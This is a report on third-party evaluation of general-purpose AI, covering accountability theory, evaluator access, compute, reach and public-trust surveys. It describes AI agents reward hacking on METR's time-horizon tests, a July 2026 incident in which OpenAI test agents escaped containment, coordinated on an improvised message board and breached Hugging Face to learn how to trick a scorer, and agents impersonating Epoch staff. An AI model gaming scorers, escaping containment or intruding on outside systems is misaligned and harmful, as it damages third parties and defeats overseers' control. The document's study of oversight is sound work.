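# Accountability and Public Trust in the Third-Party Evaluation of General-Purpose AI

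## What third-party evaluation is and how it makes a developer accountable

In a third-party evaluation of general-purpose AI, a body that is neither the company that trained the model nor its customer tests or reviews the model or the company. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers all support such evaluation in some form, partly to learn what a model can do and where it fails, and partly to hold the company accountable. A test that shows what a model can do may do little to hold the company accountable.

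### Models, evaluations and audits

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Millions of people use ChatGPT to write documents, Claude to analyse data and Stable Diffusion to generate images, Ruth Appel wrote on Princeton's technology-policy blog, Freedom to Tinker, after an October 2024 workshop. These systems can also produce intimate images of people without their consent or contribute to biased decisions.

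A model's developer is the company that trains it, which EU law calls the "provider". "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty contributors, counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art. As the state of the art advances, a model can stop being frontier without changing, even while people still use it. The proposal concentrates on developers and leaves aside firms that only build on other companies' models, because the developer controls the basic capabilities and behaviour that every later product inherits.

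Brundage and colleagues also distinguish evaluation from verification. An evaluation measures or characterises a property of a model, system or organisation, while a verification determines whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They use "assessment" to cover either or both. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the terms slightly differently. Its glossary defines an evaluation as a single test within an assessment, and the assessment as the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews.

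In the most common kind of evaluation, an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software, often another language model, grades the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It expects new third-party evaluators to start with tests of this sort because they are cheap to repeat and test every model in the same way. It also warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they wanted to measure.

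An audit is more demanding. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit therefore needs a claim or standard to check against and a conclusion that others can rely on. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks one or the other. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and evaluation of the whole system. Most of the audits in the review had no external, independent auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that the work looks more like evaluation than formal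 audit. In aviation, by comparison, third-party auditors must complete training in a set quality-management standard before they can certify anyone.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff do most of the testing of its models, and at the start they know the system and how the company built it better than any outsider can. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, therefore describes outside work as a complement to internal processes, not a replacement. Relying on in-house tests alone, however, creates a conflict of interest. At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, described a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

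Contracted testers are outsiders who work under an agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Some outside organisations run their own evaluations of early versions of a model, while others review OpenAI's methods or try the model on tasks from their own profession. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which never depends on the result, though some decline it.

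Independent testers have no contract with the developer. Academics, journalists and non-profit groups choose their own targets and usually have only the access the public has. They do not answer to the company, but *AI auditing* (2024), a study of who carries out AI audits, reports that they struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs, and that companies may retaliate or attack their methods once they publish. Government institutes fall between contracted and independent testers. Developers do not hire them, but unless the law compels access, they can test an unreleased model only with the developer's cooperation.

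Authors use conflicting labels for these groups, so a reader who moves between papers can easily misread a claim about "external" auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows the convention of older auditing fields, in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body that someone engages to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the developer has not hired, but use different names for the rest.

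| Work | A firm the developer hires to audit it | A researcher or journalist with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| *Outsider Oversight* | third-party auditor | not conventionally an auditor |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | second-party auditor | third-party auditor |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | external auditor | third-party auditor |
| *AI auditing* | internal auditor | external auditor |

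The last row, the most surprising, groups even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire with a company's own reviewers, because a contract ties them to the company. In the broad sense, third-party evaluation includes both contracted and independent testers, and the words "contracted" and "independent" then mark the important distinction.

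Not all of this outside work is a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for it. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests, by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning. They may test the same safety claims by different methods. Or they may supply expertise and staff when the developer is short of them, which the Forum describes as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. This third kind of work may well make a model safer, but it does not require the developer to do anything.

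### Accountability as a relation

Most writers on AI who define accountability draw on Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens wanted to establish whether the officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable, but he found the word nearly useless for this because people used it to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. He proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

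The actor first tells the forum what it did, and if something has gone wrong, it normally has to give reasons as well as data. The forum must then be able to question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgement, for example by approving the accounts or condemning a decision.

Bovens insists that accountability include the possibility of consequences, even if no penalty follows, because that possibility separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because the word also covers informal effects, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and because some effective forums have no power to punish. Ombudsmen and many national audit offices can expose waste and recommend changes but usually cannot enforce them. That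 is left to Parliament, which puts pressure on the minister.

For AI, the actor is the developer, but the forum is less obvious. An evaluator can be the forum if it can question the company and publish a judgement. More often, its role seems closer to that of Bovens's audit office, which investigates and leaves a regulator, a court, a large customer or the press to act on the findings. On this view, an evaluator's lack of enforcement powers is not a serious problem if someone with those powers reads the findings. The law provides some of those powers in some places.

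It is harder to say whether third-party evaluation meets the duty to explain. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, and he gives voluntary audits as an example, so a company that invites evaluators in can meet his definition even if no law requires it to. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and not be free to give any account it likes. A developer that chooses what the evaluator sees, approves the report and may decline the next evaluation comes close to failing this requirement, and whether it does fail depends on the terms of the arrangement.

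Two recent works extend the scheme to AI. *LAAF*, a 2026 framework for applications built on language models, requires five elements for the relation to hold. These are an actor, a forum, standards for judging the conduct, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications that follow. *LAAF* makes the standards explicit, whereas Bovens left them largely implied in the act of judgement. This matters for AI because Brundage and colleagues still treat a meaningful set of safety standards as a requirement for auditing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines how companies respond when people affected by an AI system demand an explanation or a remedy. The demand alone does not oblige the company to answer, and it may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse outright.

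A recent test shows how little a score alone contributes to accountability. METR, a research organisation, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a system earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the intended work. Without those cases, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

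If METR had published only the first number, readers would have had some information, which is the beginning of Bovens's first stage. But they could not have known that the number was about double what it should have been, and they could not have questioned it. They would have had no agreed standard for judging whether 13 hours was acceptable, and no one would have faced any consequences. The corrected figure, with METR's reasons for it, is far better information. Even so, the reviewers questioned a score, not what OpenAI had done or whether it had good reasons, and Bovens requires the actor to justify its conduct.

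### What the evaluator can see

How much an evaluator can find out depends on its access to the model and the company. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary for describing this access that most later work uses.

- Black-box access lets the evaluator design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the activations of its artificial neurons as it processes a text.
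- White-box access opens the full system, including its weights (the numerical parameters that the model learned in training), and lets the evaluator train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: source code, training data, documentation, the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues add an intermediate form, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. Grey-box access covers a wide range. For example, when OpenAI lets an outside group read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, the group sees more than an ordinary user does but cannot inspect the network that produced the text.

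An evaluator's contractual relationship with the developer does not determine its level of access. An independent researcher can have white-box access to a model whose developer has published the weights, and a contracted tester may get only a query interface. The first three categories of access describe increasingly close views of the model, while outside-the-box information concerns what the developer tested, found and decided. If accountability is about conduct, records of these activities may be more useful to a forum than the weights, since an evaluator could have all the weights without learning whether the developer had ignored a warning.

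### The claim under examination

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), the independent researcher Alejandro Tlaie and Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain argue that as models grow exponentially in size, capability and reach, and the risks grow with them, accountability, safety and public trust come to require "frameworks that go beyond traditional black-box methods". They compare current practice to biology without a microscope and say that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. A framework in this sense is a set of rules that settles who evaluates whom, with what access and against what standard, and what happens to the findings.

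They nonetheless call black-box assessments "a valuable tool" and say that not every external assessment has to be white-box. In their view, queries alone can reveal overt bias or a model's failure to handle unfamiliar kinds of data, but harder questions, such as whether a model is inclined to deceive, require deeper access. They propose matching the depth of access to the risk.

The claim is that the industry's growth makes it more necessary to hold developers to account, and that black-box methods are not enough to do so. Either part could be true without the other. A regulator with the power to demand answers and impose fines might build its whole case on outputs, since a model that gives working instructions for a weapon has failed regardless of its internals. Accountability would then still be needed, but black-box evidence would be enough. Black-box methods could also be inadequate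 for reasons unrelated to growth. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only on particular inputs. A small model with few users can have a backdoor, so black-box testing would have this weakness even if the industry had never grown.

The halves also call for different evidence. Whether growth has increased the need is a social question that depends on how many people rely on these models, how much harm the models could do, and who can now make a developer answer for it. Whether black-box methods suffice is mainly a technical question, which experiments can partly settle by giving evaluators different levels of access to the same model and comparing what they find. Proving the second half would not show that deeper access produces accountability, because an evaluator could examine every layer of a model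 under a non-disclosure agreement and report only to the developer, so that no forum would learn what it found.

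## How growth in size, capability and reach increases the need for outside scrutiny

The industry's growth could increase the need for accountability in several ways, some of which support outside evaluation more directly than others. A larger model costs more to train, so fewer organisations can build their own to check its developer's claims. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, sometimes even before release. A model with more users produces more failures even at the same failure rate. Each of these arguments can be checked against recent evidence, but even a sound one may justify only better testing by developers themselves.

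### Size: who can build the model, and who knows about it

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) its chips perform. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as much. By about mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

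Spending on the largest training runs is also growing, by a factor of about 2.4 each year according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. About half of that pays for specialised chips and the rest for other hardware and energy. Companies also pay for many experiments besides the final training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

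Few organisations can spend on this scale, so outsiders cannot check a doubtful result by repeating the experiment, as scientists ordinarily would. They depend on what the developer discloses, which can be very little. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no figure for eight models.

When developers disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used that curve to estimate the compute of the undisclosed model. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed fell below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

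The results of a developer's safety tests are harder to obtain than figures for a model's compute, and they matter more to anyone judging the developer's conduct. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They accept that companies have good reasons to keep some of these details confidential, so they think publication alone cannot solve this problem.

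Size only partly explains this secrecy. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took more compute than GPT-4, yet Epoch could estimate its compute with high precision from its parameter count and dataset size. A company can also keep a small model secret. Size removes one way of checking a developer's claims, but how much that matters depends on what the developer chooses to disclose.

Capabilities that only the largest models have at first soon become widely available. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch's general index of capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Outsiders can therefore study, in as much depth as they like, a model about as capable as the best closed models were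 several months earlier. This helps them learn what such models can do in general, but not how a particular closed model behaves or what its developer found and decided.

GPT-5 further complicates the argument from size. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but it probably trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. A model first learns from a huge body of data in pre-training, and the developer then refines its behaviour and skills in post-training. Until recently, most developers spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training.

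In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more again. Its comparison also counted only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

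Some regulations use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, writing in 2024, have called compute thresholds a poor proxy for risk. The GPT-5 case supports their view, since a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have ranked a weaker model above GPT-5.

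Training compute is also hard to define when a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI sees no obvious answer to whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, by which time many of them will be well behind the frontier.

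Compute still has some use as a first filter because it correlates with benchmark performance and a developer can calculate it before running any safety tests. But outsiders often cannot tell which models exceed the threshold, as Epoch's 22 uncertain cases show, so even a rule based on compute depends on what the developer reports.

### Capability: harm before release

METR's time-horizon estimates for AI agents now reach hours of human work, including about 6 hours for GPT-5.4 after correction. Cyber capabilities have grown similarly. OpenAI (2026), citing tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex, multi-step cyber operations over long periods.

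High scores do not mean that these systems can do a job reliably. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work and reported that none met the standard it sets for staff. But an unreliable model can still cause harm if it is good at something dangerous and takes many actions before anyone checks them.

Developers also test models in ways that can make the period before release more dangerous than the period after it. To find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, OpenAI ran its cyber tests without the classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) that protect its public products. The reason was sound, because a test with the safeguards on would measure the safeguards as well as the model. But it meant that the company's most capable models were working with fewer restraints on tasks that rewarded them for breaking into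 software, and only the test environment separated them from the internet.

METR had made the general argument in a January 2025 post, "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment", which explains why testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's own tests provided an example.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. More than a thousand agents were running, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI posted on 26 August 2026, attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

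The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

Warning signs appeared weeks before the intrusion. The table combines OpenAI's dates with the reporting in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

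| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and used the message board | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | The security team rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
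| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody connected the intrusion to OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | A security alert started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents and disclosed its role |

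The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. According to Axios, they also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents harmed other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, but it advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

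Hugging Face found the intrusion before the company responsible for it did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it detected and contained the attack on its own, then used AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Staff first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material, so staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. They could work out what the attacker had done, but they learned whose model had carried it out only when OpenAI told them.

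OpenAI's first public explanation also changed. On 21 July the company wrote that the agents had been trying to obtain the solutions to the test. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported their finding that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

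The incident is strong evidence that a model can cause harm before its release. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least undergone an outside evaluation before deployment, which METR summarised on 26 June. But the model that drove most of the intrusion had no release date, so it would have been missed both by checks triggered by a launch and by a regulator who examined only products on the market.

The evidence that outsiders would have prevented the harm is weaker. OpenAI had the important signs in its own records. One team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff traced suspicious activity to it on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion peaked. But the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI might have avoided the whole episode without outside help if its teams had shared warnings and it had stopped evaluations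 sooner. It conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond earlier.

Nobody outside OpenAI could question the decision of 27 June while it still mattered. In Bovens's terms there was no forum, because the people whose systems were at risk did not know about the decision. Officials with the power to demand answers got involved only afterwards. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. The investigation also found a cause in training. During one training run, agents received rewards after exploiting parts of their environment in ways OpenAI had not intended, which can reinforce that behavior. An outsider could find this in the training records, but would be unlikely to find it by questioning the finished model.

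The evidence goes beyond one incident at one company. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before deployment, according to Axios. Other evidence about the scale of the harm so far is more reassuring. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although a poll of individuals would probably miss an attack on a company's servers. Anthropic had thought its Mythos Preview model dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics point out, in an analysis by Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matches that model on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a cyber catastrophe. Greater capability increases the damage a mistake can do, but most releases have not led to damage on that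 scale.

Outside testing can create the same danger. In October 2026, during an alignment evaluation that involved the outside firm Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch reported that the agents did not access any private data. An evaluator that runs capable agents needs containment at least as good as a developer's, which may be harder for a small organisation to provide.

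### Reach: how rare failures add up

The expected number of failures equals the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses:

E = p × n

Suppose that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, that each sends one prompt a week, and that the model fails once in every million prompts. The expected number of failures is then 1,200 a week, or more than 62,000 a year. If each user sent ten prompts a week, which is more realistic, there would be 12,000 failures a week. A service with 10,000 users and the same model would average about one failure every two years at one prompt per user a week, and its owner might reasonably conclude that the model never fails.

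Under these assumptions, the developer would need a failure rate below about one in 1.2 billion to expect less than one failure a week. Safety work can also fall behind growth. If a developer halves the failure rate while use triples, failures rise by half, even though each user is safer.

The formula holds whether or not the failures are independent, but their pattern matters a great deal. Suppose the model fails only when someone asks about a particular combination of medicines, and one prompt in a million does so. The total is still 1,200 failures a week, but they all affect people who take those medicines. An average rate does not show this concentration. It also does not measure severity, and 1,200 wrong dates are a much smaller problem than one set of working instructions for a weapon. Anyone who uses the formula to argue for oversight has to specify which failures they are counting.

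The reach of AI has been growing. According to Epoch AI, in August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 17% of biology preprints acknowledged the use of language models. Some of the rise in mathematics may reflect researchers' greater willingness to disclose AI use. Longer tasks also give AI agents more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent takes 10,000 actions to finish a task, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, independently of the others, about one such task in a hundred will include a failure.

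Individual users rarely encounter a failure, and when they do, they cannot tell whether it was isolated or part of a pattern. Sometimes people do not know that an AI model was involved. US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance, according to Epoch. Someone harmed by a model's output may therefore not know whom to ask for an explanation.

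A further problem is that products built on a shared model inherit its faults, so they can all fail at once. Suppose that any model has a 10% chance of containing a particular serious fault, and compare a hundred products that each run on a separate model with a hundred that share one. The expected number of faulty products is ten in both cases. If the models are separate and their faults arise independently, the chance that all hundred products are faulty is negligible. If the products share a model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are faulty and a 90% chance that none are.

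When many products share a model, the evidence of its faults is also scattered among them. If each of the hundred products handles a million prompts a week, a shared fault that appears once in a million prompts produces about one failure a week in each. Each company sees a single odd complaint, while there are a hundred a week across the market. The companies that build on the model usually cannot repair it, and the developer may never receive their complaints. Tlaie and Farrell add that responsibility is often unclearly divided between the developer and the companies downstream, so each can blame the other when harm occurs. They also argue that the provider is a choke point because it controls the conditions of deployment, and that an evaluator who could inspect the model's internals might find a harmful capability whichever product it later appears in.

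Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that the same model can behave very differently in different products, which makes its inherent risk hard to measure in absolute terms. A fault in the shared model may be harmless in a translation tool and serious in a medical one. An evaluator who examines only the model, or only one product, can miss these differences.

### Where better in-house testing would be enough

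One way to separate the case for outside scrutiny from the case for better testing in general is to ask what the rest of society would still lack if a developer tested its models thoroughly and honestly.

A developer needs little outside help to detect the failures that come with wide reach. Its logs of real use show far more rare failures than an outsider with a few thousand test prompts is likely to see, and it can repair the model for every product at once. To improve detection alone, the developer should monitor use more closely and give downstream companies a channel for reporting faults. Outsiders become necessary when someone has to decide whether a given number of failures, such as 1,200 a week, is acceptable, because the developer earns money from the use while other people bear the failures. Brundage and colleagues observe that consumer products and food supply chains, which also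 reach almost everyone, already receive more rigorous third-party scrutiny than AI does.

Better in-house testing would not narrow the information gap that comes with closed models. Even if a developer ran perfect tests, the public could not tell them from poor ones and would have no reason to believe the results. This supports outside scrutiny in particular, though because of secrecy more than size. The argument applies to any closed model that people rely on, so it gives no reason to exempt a capable model because its training used less compute than a rule specifies.

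Thorough and honest testing would also have caught much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face intrusion. It is less certain that a company can find all the weaknesses in its own controls. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and METR reported in October 2026 that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, which METR described in March, revealed several. Both companies invited the testers in, which suggests that developers can see the limits of their own checks.

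Growth in capability is the strongest reason for accountability. This reason does not depend on compute as a stand-in for risk or on an assumed failure rate, and by July 2026 the growth had already led to harm at companies that had no part in the tests. The argument also supports outside scrutiny in particular, because the people at risk from an unreleased model do not know it exists and cannot refuse to use it. But it supports only scrutiny that reaches internal models, incident records and staff decisions, because queries to OpenAI's public products could not have examined a model the company never released.

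## What outside evaluation can do for public trust

Most people who depend on a general-purpose model will never read its developer's incident records or question its staff, so they have to decide how far to rely on the company without seeing how it behaves. Supporters of outside evaluation often argue that it would raise public trust. Even a careless evaluation could do that, so a rise in trust does not show that an evaluation was any good.

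### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to others. She rejects more trust as an aim because some people and institutions do not deserve it. Placing trust well requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. In one of her examples, a person might trust a teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone might trust a chatbot to tidy up an email but not to work out the dose of a medicine.

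Suppose that 40% of the public trusts a careful developer and 40% trusts a careless one. An advertising campaign that raises both figures to 60% increases average trust, but it also leads more people to rely on the careless company. An evaluation that changes the figures to 60% for the careful developer and 20% for the careless one leaves the average at 40%. On O'Neill's view, the evaluation has succeeded and the campaign has done harm, even though the campaign would look better in a poll of average trust.

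*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments on certification labels for AI, distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that users perceive. Ordinary users cannot assess actual trustworthiness, so they rely on their perception of it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) treats the accuracy of that perception as a problem to solve before asking whether people trust a system too much or too little.

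De Almeida and colleagues use a standard model in which trustworthiness has three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. A developer can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a skilled company may hide bad results, or an honest one may not know how to test for a dangerous capability. Testing a model's outputs gives evidence mostly of the developer's ability and little of its integrity.

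### What the surveys measure

The largest recent survey is KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), led by researchers at the University of Melbourne. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reported that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Many people evidently rely on AI without trusting it much, so low trust alone does not protect them.

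Several American surveys ask narrower questions. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed both the public and AI experts. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes from a separate series with Bentley University. YouGov (2026) polled for *The Economist* in February. AP-NORC (2026), run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published its findings in September.

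| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | AI experts | The same | 55% had little or none |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | AI's capability to make fair and unbiased decisions | 2% trusted it fully, 29% somewhat |
| YouGov | US adults | Trust in AI | 58% had not much or none |
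| Gallup | US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% had a lot or some |
| AP-NORC | US adults | Whether information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual | 49% were not very or not at all confident |

The Pew figures reported in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) are the most striking, because experts were almost as doubtful about the companies as everyone else. Public distrust is therefore hard to dismiss as ignorance of the technology.

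Wording affects the results a good deal. Gallup found that 39% of Americans think AI currently does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 52% think it does equal amounts of each. AP-NORC asked about the next decade and found that 52% expect more harm than good. KPMG's figures look more favourable to the industry. In advanced economies, 64% of people expressed confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, but that total includes people who reported only "moderate" confidence.

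*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that people with more exposure to AI consistently trust it more. This may be because people who already trust AI are more willing to use it. The recent American trend does not fit the idea that familiarity alone builds trust. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they knew at least something about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27% from 2025 to 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a separate survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged despite more use.

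### Support for independent testing

In the survey that Vigers and Lall reported, 72% of Americans said that independent experts should run safety tests and evaluations of AI before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. The figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one, and most of those who chose experts probably do not want them to replace every other tester.

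KPMG's survey was less favorable to outside evaluation. It asked people whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system if each of eight safeguards were in place. Assurance by an independent third party ranked last, with 74% agreeing. The right to opt out of having one's data used ranked first, at 86%, and 82% said the same about knowing who was accountable if something went wrong. KPMG, an accounting firm, has been developing AI auditing services, so the low ranking does not serve its commercial interest.

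These answers show that people like the idea of independent testing, but they are weaker evidence that testing would change anyone's mind. The statement describes a hypothetical system, "somewhat agree" counts as agreement, and at least four-fifths of respondents agreed with nearly every safeguard KPMG listed. It would be odd for a respondent to say that a safeguard made them less willing to trust a system.

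KPMG also built a statistical model of the factors associated with trust in AI. The strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined belief that existing laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. The next strongest was the expected benefits of AI, at 0.23. KPMG reads this as a case for better institutions. But confidence in these organisations is itself a form of trust, so the model partly uses trust to predict trust. The model also uses only one round of survey answers, so it cannot show whether good safeguards make people trust AI or whether trusting people assume that the safeguards are good.

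### Experiments with labels

An experiment can test whether an evaluation's result affects public trust by showing it to some people and not to others. Researchers have mostly tested certification labels, similar to those on organic food. According to De Almeida and colleagues, this is because auditors write mainly for regulators and experts, and few users could understand a full audit report.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, combined 12 interviews with a census-representative survey of 302 people in Switzerland. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and ease worries about privacy and data protection. People preferred labels more strongly when the stakes were high. The study found that ordinary users understand and welcome labels, but it compared their attitudes in described situations and did not follow people using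 a system.

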